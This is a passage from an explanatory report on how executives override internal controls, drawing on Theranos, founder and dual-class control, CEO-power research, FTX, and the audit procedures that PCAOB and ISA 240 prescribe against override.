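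If an Edison failed a quality-control check, staff were not supposed to use it for patients, but they could switch to another. Switching can make the check almost useless. Suppose a sound type of machine passes 95% of its checks, a faulty type passes 75%, and staff may try up to three machines, which fail independently. Their chance of finding one that passes is 99.99% with the sound type and 98.4% with the faulty type, so finding one is almost no evidence of which type they have. Staff could better distinguish the types by how often the machines fail, and the frequency of failures was what worried Cheung.

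Kingshuk Das, a later laboratory director at Theranos, reviewed the data and found several occasions in 2014 and 2015 when the company had reported patients' results after the Edison failed quality control. This account comes from the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), which argues the prosecution's side but cites the trial record. CMS inspectors also found that the laboratory had kept reporting results after quality control failures.

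Theranos had no quality-control procedure for the Edison before May 15, 2014, eight months after the launch at Walgreens, according to CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016). The company replied that it had run checks before that date, and its data supported this. But it could not explain what had determined the number of checks, their frequency, or the criteria for failure. Without criteria set in advance, someone could decide whether a check had failed after seeing the result.

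Nonsensical results should also have raised the alarm. Das told Holmes that the Edison was reporting a prostate marker in women's blood, though it should have found the marker only in men's. Holmes gave explanations that prosecutors call implausible. Adam Rosendorff, who directed the laboratory from April 2013 to November 2014, testified that he felt pressure to explain away problematic results when patients and doctors complained. One patient received a positive HIV result, but two later tests showed that she did not have the virus. Another received results suggesting that she would miscarry, though her pregnancy was healthy.

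Every laboratory makes some mistakes, so these cases don't establish Theranos's error rate, and the data that might have established it is lost. A grand jury demanded a working copy of the database that, according to Holmes, held all the company's patient results and quality-control data. Theranos handed over a copy that investigators could not open, and dismantled the original four days later. The trial judge blamed the loss on deliberate actions by third parties, including the company's lawyers.

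### Proficiency tests on other machines

Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran its proficiency tests on other makers' machines while it tested patients' samples on its own machine, the Edison. Good grades therefore didn't show whether the Edison was accurate. When the laboratory ran the same tests on both kinds of machine, Pandori saw large differences in the results. Rosendorff, too, said management was unwilling to do proficiency testing properly.

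Theranos was hard to grade because proficiency-testing programmes prefer to compare a laboratory with others that use the same equipment, and no other laboratory had an Edison. Comparing the Edison's results with those from established machines was a reasonable substitute, but only if managers were prepared to act on a bad result.

The Ninth Circuit later ruled that parts of Pandori and Rosendorff's testimony were expert opinion, which the trial court should have screened before the jury heard it. The court added that both men would easily have qualified as experts, so the ruling does little to weaken their evidence.

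Theranos also mishandled proficiency results from a conventional Siemens machine. In one round in 2014, the testing programme had no peer group for Theranos's measurements of troponin, a protein that doctors use to detect heart attacks. CMS instead compared them with the range for all participants and found four of the five values unacceptable. The laboratory had apparently built its own, wider range from other groups' averages. Nothing in the letter suggests that Holmes or Balwani ordered this, and it may just have been bad practice.

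### What the inspectors found

In 2013 Holmes steered inspectors along a route where they saw only other makers' machines, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. The next inspection, in late 2015, was for a routine renewal and to investigate a complaint. CMS found that the laboratory failed five of CLIA's main conditions, including those on its director and its testing staff. The failings in haematology put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Business Insider's *A very damning letter* cites CMS data showing that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories had a deficiency in that category. One problem, according to KFF Health News' *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*, was that Theranos reported results of an important clotting test without making sure that its quality control was acceptable.

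Theranos said in a statement that the findings did not reflect the current state of the laboratory (quoted in Nusca, 2016). CMS was not satisfied with the company's formal reply, which cited exhibits that were not in the package, promised audits without saying how they would be done, and repeatedly stated, without showing any basis, that the company expected no effect on patients.

In March 2016 Theranos voided every patient result the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015, between 50,000 and 60,000 in total. FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years* reported that CMS imposed sanctions in July, including a two-year ban on Holmes. The inspection worked because the inspectors did not answer to Holmes and, on their second visit, looked at the quality-control records. But they finished that visit more than two years after the first Walgreens customer had blood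 drawn.

### The laboratory director's authority

Rosendorff had the formal power to stop the laboratory from reporting results he did not trust. He took his concerns to Holmes and Balwani, and concluded that they cared more about publicity and fundraising than about patients. He resigned in November 2014, saying he felt "pressured to vouch for results" he had no confidence in. He took steps to preserve evidence. His departure also left Holmes and Balwani free to choose a replacement less likely to object.

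Theranos then hired Sunil Dhawan, Balwani's dermatologist. He visited the laboratory twice and worked roughly ten hours for the company that year. CMS found that staff were using procedures the director had not signed, although the laboratory's rules required his signature first. When Theranos told the agency that its earlier directors had left, CMS replied that it would still hold Dhawan responsible for every deficiency it had cited. The director who knew the least about the laboratory was therefore formally blamed for it, though CMS also addressed its letter to Holmes and Balwani as owners.

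Requiring directors to visit the laboratory would not have solved this. Under an amendment that regulators published in December 2023, directors must visit at least once every six months, and the two minimum visits must be at least four months apart. Dhawan's two visits could have met that requirement. The PCAOB would call a financial control deficient if the person operating it lacked authority, and the laboratory director at Theranos lacked authority even when Rosendorff held the post.

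Das, who had held a similar post at UCLA, accepted the job in December 2015 and reported directly to Holmes. His review found that every patient result from the Edison might have been affected, and he told Holmes that the machines had apparently not worked "from the very beginning". Holmes blamed poor laboratory practice and fought to include that explanation in the company's reply to CMS. But Das's assessment went to the agency, and Theranos voided the results. Das got much further than Rosendorff had, probably because a regulator was by then waiting for an answer.

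### How Holmes and Balwani answered objections

Some objections came before the launch. By September 2013, Theranos had not validated any patient tests on its own devices, and several scientists resigned. One of them, Surekha Gangakhedkar, had worked on the devices for years and described persistent faults in each version. Holmes answered that she had made a promise to Walgreens and had little choice. Walgreens had made its next payment conditional on the launch.

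In early 2014 Cheung and a colleague, Tyler Shultz, raised concerns about quality control failures. Shultz, whose grandfather sat on the board, went directly to Holmes. Employees testified that Holmes and Balwani dismissed such concerns or blamed something other than the device. But in private texts to each other, the two described the laboratory as a disaster zone.

An employee who was unhappy with these answers had nobody else to go to inside the company. According to the SEC, Holmes and Balwani were Theranos's only senior managing executives, and Holmes's special shares gave her almost complete voting control, so the directors could not easily have removed her.

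In 2015 Balwani identified Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff as sources for John Carreyrou, who was investigating the company for the *Wall Street Journal*. Holmes tried to silence them by threatening lawsuits. At her trial she admitted she had been aggressive and said she regretted it. She also conceded that the CMS inspection had confirmed the quality-control problems that Cheung and Shultz had reported almost two years earlier.

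### The verdicts and the appeals

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani with the same 12 counts of fraud and conspiracy, and separate juries tried them.

| Counts | Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 3–5 | Wire fraud against three investors who bought shares in 2013 | No verdict | Guilty |
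| 6–8 | Wire fraud against three investors who bought shares in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| 9 | Wire fraud involving a patient | Dismissed during the trial | Guilty |
| 10–12 | Wire fraud involving patients | Not guilty | Guilty |

The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million between them. Holmes had already settled the SEC's civil case and agreed to give up majority voting control, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018).

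Holmes was convicted of deceiving investors, not patients. Her jury did not have to decide whether she overrode the laboratory's controls. The judge told jurors that they could use the CMS report only as evidence of her state of mind, and could not find her guilty merely because she might have broken regulations. The argument that management overrode the controls therefore rests on the testimony and the inspection rather than the verdicts.

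The Ninth Circuit upheld both defendants' convictions and sentences in February 2025. It later refused to rehear Holmes's case, according to ABC7 News' *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition to have fraud conviction appeal*, and turned down Balwani's request in December. The Supreme Court has declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Field's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* (October 6, 2026). Holmes has asked President Trump to shorten her sentence, and her request was pending in January, according to Reuters' *Theranos Founder Holmes Asks Trump to Commute Prison Sentence* (2026). Faheid's *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026) reports that she may leave prison for a halfway house in August 2027.

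### Good faith and delegation

Amy Saharia, who argued Holmes's appeal, told the judges that many good people at Theranos thought they had good technology, and that Holmes too believed what she was telling investors, according to Courthouse News. The defence also argued that Rosendorff was incompetent and that this had hidden the laboratory's problems from Holmes. Her lawyers cross-examined him for more than four days.

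Parts of this account are plausible. Balwani ran the laboratory, and CMS found many ordinary failings there, including badly trained staff and freezers at the wrong temperature. The split verdicts are also consistent with Balwani knowing more than Holmes about what patients were receiving. But the two juries heard different evidence, and an acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove the charge.

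Delegation is a weaker explanation for Holmes's conduct after Gangakhedkar, Shultz and Rosendorff had warned her. If she thought Rosendorff incompetent, she had good reason to want a stronger successor than a dermatologist who came in twice. Delegation also cannot explain what she did herself. She admitted adding the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies to favourable reports that Theranos had written. She then sent these reports to Walgreens as the companies' independent validation.

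Patients would have received the same results whatever Holmes believed, but her beliefs matter to whether this was management override in COSO's sense, which requires an illegitimate purpose. A chief executive who sincerely trusted the Edison and blamed the laboratory for each failed check would have shown very bad judgement, but would not have committed override.

### Measurements and account balances

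An executive who controls a laboratory's staff can overrule a test result much as he can overrule an account balance. At WorldCom, Scott Sullivan could decide what profit he wanted and have an accountant enter it. Holmes could not dictate what a machine found in a blood sample, but she and Balwani controlled the employees who decided which machine would take the proficiency test, whether a failed run counted, and whether to send the result to the patient.

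Someone else can often repeat a test, as the patient with the false HIV result found, which is an advantage over estimates such as WorldCom's accruals. Outsiders can often repeat safety tests on AI models too, if the AI lab gives them the model it actually uses.

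## Founder control and powerful chief executives

The board's power to dismiss the chief executive is a company's strongest internal check on override. At Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes's special shares left the board with almost no power to dismiss her. Other chief executives weaken this check by chairing the board, filling it with people they chose, or raising money from private investors who accept few rights. The main study of companies where the chief executive picked the directors and senior executives finds somewhat more fraud and a lower chance of detection. The evidence on founders and on shares with extra votes is much more mixed.

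### Extra votes

Shareholders elect a company's directors, normally with one vote per share. A company with dual-class shares gives some shares more votes than others, and the founder usually keeps the shares with more votes. Suppose a founder holds 15 million shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 85 million with one vote each. She has 150 million of the 235 million votes, or about 64%, although she owns only 15% of the company. In an ordinary election she can choose every director, even if all the other shareholders vote against her.

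More generally, if she owns a fraction *s* of the shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, her part of the vote is *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*). She has a majority when *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, she can sell down to just over 9.1% of the company and keep control. With 20 votes, she needs less than 5%.

| Founder's stake | Her votes at one per share | Her votes at ten per share |
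|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% |
| 15% | 15% | 64% |
| 30% | 30% | 81% |

The gap between votes and ownership also makes abuse cheaper for her. Say she has the company overpay by $10 million for a business she owns privately. She gains $10 million and bears $1.5 million of the loss through her 15% stake. If she had needed 64% of the shares to get 64% of the votes, she would have borne $6.4 million.

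According to Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2023) in *Dual Class Stock*, dual-class shares used to be mainly a way for insiders at family-owned and media companies to keep control, but technology founders have since adopted them. Adams and Ferreira (2026) report in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that these shares have become increasingly common among American companies going public. Snap sold the public shares that carried no votes, which *Importance of Inferior Voting Rights* treats as more serious for investors than the structures at Google and Facebook.

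### The chair and private investors

The chair of a board usually sets its agenda and runs its meetings, so a chief executive who is also chair has a large say in what the directors discuss, including her own performance. Extra votes can protect this arrangement. In 2018 several institutional investors wanted Facebook, now Meta, to separate the two jobs, because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held both. He used the extra votes from his dual-class shares to block the change (Bai, Khurana and Wang, 2023, *Patrolling the Securities Laws*).

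Private companies generally don't have to follow the stock exchanges' rules on independent directors or assess their controls each year under Section 404. Their investors have to bargain for protections such as a board seat, a veto over certain decisions or a right to see the accounts. If many investors want to buy in, the founder can turn down those who ask for too much. Investors in a private company also can't easily sell their shares when they lose confidence in the founder. In a public company, such sales can lower the share price, which can alert other investors.

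### Experts on the audit committee

American regulators responded to Enron and WorldCom partly by requiring listed companies to have independent audit committees and to disclose whether a financial expert sits on them. In *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016) tested whether such expertise still helps when the chief executive is powerful. Every company in their sample had a fully independent audit committee. They measured the chief executive's power with an index of ten characteristics, and judged the committees' effectiveness by the incidence of internal control weaknesses.

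Companies with more financial expertise on the committee had fewer weaknesses when the chief executive had little power. This association shrank steadily as the chief executive's power increased, and it disappeared at high levels of power. The pattern was stronger at companies whose chief executives profited more from trading company shares.

Counting weaknesses is an imperfect test of a company's controls, because researchers can count only the weaknesses that someone has found and reported. A powerful chief executive may discourage staff from reporting weaknesses, which would make the company's controls look better than they are. An expert committee may find problems that a less able one would miss, which would make its company's controls look worse.

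A powerful chief executive may also keep the best experts out of important positions. According to *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (2023), effective accounting experts were less likely to chair the audit committee at companies with powerful chief executives. Where such experts were absent, powerful chief executives tended to use their discretion over the accounts to meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts. Chief executives seem to have influenced the choice informally, for example through friends on the committee that nominates directors, although the rules bar them from taking part. The experts did not seem to be avoiding these companies. Lisic and colleagues found that their own result did not depend on the chief executive's involvement in choosing directors, so experts who do get onto the committee may still be less effective under a powerful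 chief executive.

### Who appointed the executives and directors

The most direct evidence on hand-picked colleagues comes from *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015), which studied 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006 and identified 309 cases of alleged fraud in which the chief executive was among the accused. For each company and year, the researchers calculated the fraction of directors who got their jobs during the chief executive's tenure, and the same fraction for the four most senior executives below him. These fractions rise the longer he stays, so the analysis controlled for his time in office.

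Long (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)*, reports that fraud was 20% more likely, and its detection 12% less likely, if all four executives had got their jobs under the current chief executive than if none had. If all the directors had got their jobs that way, fraud was 19% more likely and its detection 14% less likely. Old ties, such as having attended the same university or worked for the same employer, made no significant difference. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people feel more loyalty to someone who gave them their job than to someone who shares their background.

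These results seem to conflict with Beasley and colleagues' finding that audit committee members at fraud companies were hardly more likely than those at similar companies to have joined under the current chief executive. But that comparison covered only frauds the SEC had found, and an executive's appointments can affect both how much fraud occurs and how much is found.

The two effects can cancel out. Suppose 10% of companies whose directors all joined before the chief executive took office are committing fraud, and one fraud in three is detected. These figures are close to Dyck and colleagues' estimates for large public companies. The second column applies Long's percentages as relative changes.

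| | No directors appointed under the chief executive | All directors appointed under the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Committing fraud | 100 | 119 |
| Fraud exposed | 33 | 34 |
| Fraud still hidden | 67 | 85 |

A researcher who saw only the exposed frauds would find almost no difference between these groups, although the second has 18 more hidden frauds.

Khanna and colleagues could not observe undetected frauds, so they used a statistical model that estimates the chance of committing fraud and the chance of detection separately. Such a model needs factors that affect one chance but not the other. If the researchers choose those factors badly, an effect on detection may appear as an effect on committing fraud, or the reverse. Long also points out that the large accounting frauds of the period began before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the effects may be different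 today.

The fraud could also lead to the appointments. A chief executive who is already committing fraud has good reason to replace people who might object. The order matters less to a board judging its own chief executive than to a researcher, because a run of loyal appointments is a reason to look harder either way. It is still weak evidence against any particular person, since honest chief executives also appoint people they trust. It raises a starting suspicion of 10% only to about 12%.

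The earlier model of helpers assumed that an executive who picked his ten helpers cut the chance of a report from 89% to 18%. Khanna and colleagues' estimates imply a much smaller effect, a relative fall of 12–14%, so the model may exaggerate the problem. But their study counts everyone appointed during a chief executive's tenure, most of whom he presumably hired to do an ordinary job, so it probably understates what he gains by choosing people who will keep quiet.

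### Pressure on finance chiefs

The chief financial officer matters more than most appointees, because she supervises the controls over the accounts. In *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2010) asked whether CFOs falsify accounts to enrich themselves or because the chief executive pushes them into it. They studied 676 companies that the SEC accused of manipulating their accounts between 1982 and 2005, according to the Foster School of Business's *Who Cooks the Books?*, and compared them with companies that faced no such accusation.

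The proportion of finance chiefs' pay tied to the share price did not differ significantly between the accused companies and others, which suggests that the finance chiefs at the accused companies did not act for money. Their chief executives did have significantly more pay tied to the share price than chief executives elsewhere, and had more power over their companies. Finance chiefs had also left the accused companies at a higher rate in the three years before the manipulation began, which would make sense if some of them lost their jobs for refusing to take part. In its releases, the SEC was more likely to describe the chief executive than the finance chief as having orchestrated the scheme.

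Together these findings make pressure the better explanation, but each could have another. Finance chiefs may leave because the company is struggling, which also makes executives more tempted to falsify results. The SEC's descriptions may rely on finance chiefs who cooperated with investigators and had good reason to blame their boss. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the comparison companies may have been manipulating their accounts undetected. They also assume that the finance chief knew about the fraud, which may be wrong if the chief executive worked directly with a sales division.

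The pattern does not fit every case. At WorldCom, the evidence against Scott Sullivan was much more direct than the evidence against the chief executive. At Enron, Andrew Fastow made far more money from his partnerships than would be expected of a subordinate acting out of fear.

If pressure is the usual cause, changing how companies pay their finance chiefs will not do much. Feng and colleagues suggest that the board or the audit committee should be more involved in hiring, evaluating and retaining finance chiefs. Terry Shevlin, one of the researchers, said that separating the finance chief from the chief executive is difficult in practice, though some companies have the finance chief report directly to the audit committee.

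### Founders

Founders may have more reason than hired chief executives not to override controls. A founder often has most of her wealth and reputation in one company, and may plan to stay for decades, so she loses more if false accounts come to light. In *The wrong comparison*, Reeb similarly argues that families' long, concentrated stake lets suppliers and employees trust their promises more than those of scattered shareholders. But a founder who regards the company as her life's work may also be more willing to lie to save it.

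Bai and colleagues compared founder-led companies with others in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and some smaller American companies, from 1997 to 2016. The founder-led companies were more profitable and had an 11.5% lower risk of shareholder lawsuits. They faced no more SEC enforcement releases on accounting and had to correct overstated profits no more often. They also had smaller discretionary accruals, the part of a company's accounting estimates that its business activity does not explain. Researchers treat large discretionary accruals as a sign of manipulation.

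The SEC opened confidential investigations of founder-led companies more often than of other companies. The average chance of an investigation in a given year was 4.4%, and having a founder in charge raised it by 0.8 percentage points, or 18%. Bai and colleagues found little sign of worse accounting at founder-led companies, so they think the SEC was reacting to the founders' power, fame, overconfidence and appetite for risk.

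That is probably part of the answer, but their measures of honest accounting have gaps. Accruals reflect the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow, so a company that invents both revenue and matching cash, as Wirecard apparently did, can have small accruals. A lack of enforcement releases may also mean that it is harder to build a case against powerful founders.

Bai and colleagues also cite Dechow and colleagues (1996), who found that founders were more likely than other chief executives to misstate earnings. The findings may differ partly because of company size. Companies in the S&P 1500 are established, and many founders who falsified their accounts would never have got their companies into the index. The companies in Beasley and colleagues' fraud study were much smaller.

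Founders' effect on their companies is also hard to measure because boards are more likely to push out a founder when the company is in trouble, so the founders still in charge tend to lead healthier companies. Bai and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by studying companies that lost a founder to death or illness, which has little to do with how the business is doing. After the loss, the chance of an SEC investigation fell by 18 percentage points. That drop is about four times the average chance of being investigated, so the estimate probably depends on a small and unusual group of companies.

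### Dual-class companies

Research on dual-class shares is mostly about whether they make a company less valuable to outside shareholders, not whether its controls work. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* compares American dual-class companies by the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership. Where the gap was wider, chief executives were paid more and companies were more likely to make acquisitions that cost shareholders money. Outside shareholders also put a lower value on each dollar of cash these companies held, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it.

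Companies choose their share structure, however, and those that choose two classes may differ in other ways. *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation* (Lel, Netter and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by measuring how the whole stock market reacted to regulatory events. Risk-adjusted returns rose when an event made dual-class shares less likely and fell when one made them more likely. Investors therefore seem to consider the structure harmful on balance, though other news may have moved prices on the same days, and investors can be wrong.

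There is also some evidence that controls restrain people who hold extra votes. When both classes of a company's shares trade, those with more votes often cost more. If they sell for $105 and the others for $100, the extra $5 is roughly what buyers will pay for influence over the company, including any private gains it brings. Gao and Zhang (2019), in *The Impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Dual-Class Voting Premium*, found that this premium fell sharply after the Act at dual-class companies that its main provisions targeted. Those provisions made boards more independent, improved internal controls and increased the risk of lawsuits. Because these changes came together, it is unclear from the study how much the controls contributed.

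Defenders of dual-class shares point to the record of scandals. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Re-Thinking The Hostility Towards Dual-Class Share Structures* (2024) lists nine collapses, including Enron, WorldCom and Wirecard, and says all nine had a single class of shares. One of them, Arthur Andersen, was a partnership. The other eight are weak evidence for dual-class shares, because most listed companies have a single class. Even if one company in ten had two classes, eight companies picked at random would all have a single class 43% of the time. The list does show that executives can defeat controls without extra votes. But the article also warns about Conrad Black of Hollinger International, a dual-class company. Prosecutors charged him with fraud after he diverted its assets to himself. Elizabeth Holmes also held shares with extra votes at Theranos.

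Adams and Ferreira conclude that research on the value of dual-class shares remains inconclusive. They suspect this is partly because studies focus on how founders entrench themselves, and would like researchers to consider founders' visions for their companies as well.

Votes and job titles are also crude measures of an executive's power over the people who operate controls. Neither Fastow nor Sullivan had shares with extra votes or chaired the board, so a researcher using these measures would have missed both. They had authority over the finance staff and the trust of the directors, which are much harder to measure.

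### FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by its co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. John Ray, who had overseen Enron's liquidation, took over as chief executive and wrote in a declaration to the bankruptcy court that month that Bankman-Fried had controlled every part of the group. As far as Ray knew, no investor apart from the founders owned more than 2% of any part, so none had a large enough stake to demand much.

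According to Ray, many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. FTX had no central control of its cash and no accurate list of its bank accounts. Employees requested payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis. Bankman-Fried often used messages set to delete automatically after a short time and encouraged his staff to do the same.

Much of what went wrong at FTX was not management override in COSO's sense, because the company often had no procedure to override and nobody whose job was to object. By contrast, the chief financial officer who paid for a machine that didn't exist had to mislead a clerk, a bookkeeper and a reviewer.

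FTX did have one strong automated control, software that closed a customer's positions when losses had used up too much of the collateral. Ray reported that FTX had secretly exempted Alameda, Bankman-Fried's own trading firm, from parts of this rule. Accounting firms had audited the group's two main exchange businesses, but Ray told the court he had substantial concerns about the figures in those accounts. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023.

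## Audit procedures aimed at override

An auditor who has tested a company's controls over payments and found them sound can normally check fewer individual payments. She can't rely on controls this way to rule out override, because an executive can get past controls that pass every test. In its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, the PCAOB therefore tells auditors to carry out three procedures against override, however sound the controls look. They examine journal entries, review past estimates for bias, and evaluate the business purpose of significant unusual transactions.

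The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) applies the same rule in its own fraud standard, ISA 240. Under the current text, which appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the risk of override varies between companies but is "nevertheless present in all entities". An exemption for well-controlled companies would also be easy to exploit, because an executive could build good controls to qualify for it and then override them.

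Both boards also ask for professional scepticism, a questioning mind and a critical view of the evidence. The PCAOB wants auditors to keep the possibility of fraud in mind whatever they believe about the managers' honesty, and to avoid assuming that managers are either honest or dishonest. This is hard in practice, because an auditor who has worked with a finance chief for five years without trouble has some evidence that he is honest. That evidence is weak, since a well-hidden fraud would have looked the same. The required procedures help because the auditor has to perform them even if she trusts him.

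### Journal entries

The auditor first finds out who can start a journal entry, who approves it, and whether it leaves a written record. She asks the accounting staff whether they have seen anything unusual. Then she obtains a list of the period's entries and checks that it is complete, for example by adding the entries to the opening balances and comparing the result with the closing balances. She also needs the adjustments that managers make outside the ledger, such as changes to the draft accounts when combining the results of several subsidiaries.

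A large company may make hundreds of thousands of entries a year, so auditors often use software to pick out the suspicious ones. The PCAOB lists features that false entries often have:

- they affect unrelated, unusual or seldom-used accounts;
- the person who made them does not normally make entries;
- someone recorded them at the end of the period or after the books had closed, with little or no explanation;
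- someone made them while preparing the accounts and gave no account numbers;
- the amounts are round or always end in the same digits.

The auditor concentrates on the end of the reporting period, when people often make false entries, and considers whether to test the rest of the year too. She then examines the documents behind each entry she selects. A missing document is a warning sign, though honest people also lose documents. An auditor could filter a log of changes to an AI model's training in much the same way.

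Filtering for some of these features would have picked out WorldCom's false entries. Checking who made them would not have helped, because Betty Vinson and her colleagues made entries all the time. But Arthur Andersen was not allowed to see the ledger, so it could not filter the entries. ISA 240 (Revised) lists denial of access to records as a circumstance that may indicate fraud.

Filters can greatly improve an auditor's chances of finding false entries. In a hypothetical example, a company makes 200,000 entries in a year, five of them false, and the auditor's filters flag 400.

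| Entries the auditor examines | Chance that at least one is false |
|---|---|
| 40 at random from all 200,000 | 0.1% |
| 40 at random from the 400 flagged, if the filters caught one of the five false entries | 10% |
| 40 at random from the 400 flagged, if the filters caught all five | 41% |
| All 400 flagged, if the filters caught at least one | 100% |

The auditor still has to recognise the entry as false when she sees the documents behind it. An executive who knows which filters auditors commonly use can choose an uneven amount and a busy account, have the regular clerk make the entry in an ordinary month, and supply a forged contract. He can also have someone change the amounts that software posts automatically, which may leave little or no visible evidence, or keep the entry off the list that the auditor receives. These methods take more planning, and usually more help, than the phone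 calls and emails that were enough at WorldCom.

### Past estimates

An auditor often can't tell whether this year's estimate is right, but she can see how earlier ones turned out. In a retrospective review, she compares the previous year's estimates with what happened, concentrating on those where she sees a risk of fraud. She looks for bias in the managers' judgement that may also affect this year's figures. The PCAOB adds that the review is not meant to question last year's audit, since the auditor did not have hindsight then.

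Suppose a manufacturer repairs faulty goods for free. At the end of each year it sets aside a reserve for repairs to the goods it sold that year, and it pays for all those repairs during the following year. If the reserve is too small, the shortfall reduces the following year's profit.

| Year | Reserve ($m) | Actual cost of repairs ($m) | Shortfall ($m) | Overstatement of that year's profit ($m) |
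|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Each year's shortfall raises that year's profit and lowers the next year's. In year 2, for example, the new shortfall adds $2 million to profit and the previous one takes away $1 million. The shortfall therefore has to grow by $1 million a year to keep adding $1 million to each year's profit. If the auditor treats errors below $2 million as unimportant, she might accept each year's profit. But by the end of year 4 the reserve is $4 million too low, a quarter of what the company needs.

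Four low estimates in a row do not prove bias. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, all four would be low one time in 16. A company with ten such estimates would have a 48% chance of at least one such run by luck. Repair costs were also rising, and honest forecasters often lag behind a trend.

The auditor can test that explanation by calculating what a simple, honest method would have produced. If the managers had reserved the latest known cost of repairs, they would have set aside $10 million, $12 million and $14 million in years 2 to 4, and fallen $2 million short each year. They actually set aside $10 million, $11 million and $12 million. A lag therefore explains all of the $2 million shortfall in year 2 but only half of the $4 million shortfall in year 4.

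Now suppose the company beat its profit target every year by less than $1 million, and the finance chief had cut the repair department's proposed figure. The auditor has good reason to treat the reserve as a fraud risk. She can make her own estimate, ask the repair department why its figure was higher, and recheck the company's other estimates. A reserve that is always too high deserves the same attention, because managers can release the excess in a bad quarter, as WorldCom's did.

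The auditor can't complete the review until the outcome is known, which could take decades for the cost of cleaning up a polluted site. An executive can also shift the bias from one estimate to another. He might understate the reserve for repairs for two years, then correct it and understate bad debts instead, so that no single estimate errs in the same direction for long. ISA 240 (Revised) addresses this by requiring auditors who find signs of bias to re-evaluate the estimates as a whole.

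### Unusual transactions

Auditors also look for significant transactions that fall outside a company's normal business or seem unusual in their timing, size or nature. They find these by questioning managers, reading the minutes of board meetings and following up odd journal entries. Under the PCAOB's rules, they read the documents for each transaction, compare them with the managers' explanation, and check whether the right people approved the deal and whether the other party can afford what it has promised. They then judge whether the transaction has a real business purpose or whether managers may have arranged it to falsify the accounts or hide a theft.

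The PCAOB's warning signs fit Enron's dealings with Talon, the first of its Raptor companies, closely.

| Warning sign | Enron and Talon |
|---|---|
| The deal is overly complex | It combined shares, notes, a promise of $50 million and a put option |
| It involves a related party | LJM2, the partnership that Andrew Fastow ran, was Talon's supposedly independent owner |
| The other party cannot pay without the company's help | Talon would have had to pay mostly with Enron's own shares |
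| The deal lacks commercial substance | Enron bought protection against a fall in its share price from a company that depended on that price |
| It helps the company reach financial targets | It let Enron report income that offset its losses on investments |

The procedure depends on an auditor who is willing to tell a client that a deal makes no business sense. Andersen had helped design Enron's Raptors, and Enron's board had approved most of them, so neither a better checklist nor a check for approval would have helped much.

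An executive can escape the review by making a transaction look ordinary. For example, he could sell a normal quantity of goods to a regular customer and secretly agree to take them back after year-end. The PCAOB accepts that an auditor may not discover a side agreement if neither party discloses it. The executive can also hide his connection to the other party to a transaction, as Michael Kopper's role in Chewco was hidden from Enron's board.

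### Surprise and outside evidence

Executives who have been through several audits know what the auditor usually tests. WorldCom's staff moved false assets out of an account because they knew Andersen was planning to test it. Partly for this reason, ISA 240 (Revised) requires "an element of unpredictability" in the auditor's choice of procedures. The auditor might test an account that is normally too small to matter, or change how she selects samples.

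Auditors can also visit unannounced. The PCAOB suggests counting cash without warning, or counting the stock at every site on the same day so that nobody can move goods between warehouses ahead of the auditor. She can open boxes, too, and check that the stacks aren't hollow. A surprise works only if managers don't learn of it in advance, which is hard to ensure if she needs their staff to let her in or prepare the records.

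Auditors can also ask banks, customers and suppliers to confirm what the company has told them. Confirming the amount a customer owes may not be enough, because the customer may have a right to return the goods. Auditors can therefore ask the customer, in writing and in conversation, about the terms of the sale and any side agreements. They can also compare the company's claims with physical limits. If the company reports selling more goods than its factories can make, some of the sales may be fictitious.

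ISA 240 (Revised) stresses that the auditor must keep control of the confirmation process. She should be suspicious if managers refuse to let her send a request, or if the reply comes from an unfamiliar email address, leaves out her original message or contains unusual disclaimers. One of the standard's examples is a bank's reply that a subsidiary's account did not exist. But a confirmation is unreliable if the person who signs it isn't independent, as Wirecard's false confirmations showed.

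### What ISA 240 (Revised) changes

All 16 members of the IAASB voted for the revised standard in March 2025, and the board issued it that July. According to the IAASB fact sheet *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, more than 130 jurisdictions use the board's standards. The revision covers periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so for companies with calendar financial years it will first apply to their 2027 accounts. Audits under the PCAOB's standards continue to follow *AS 2401*.

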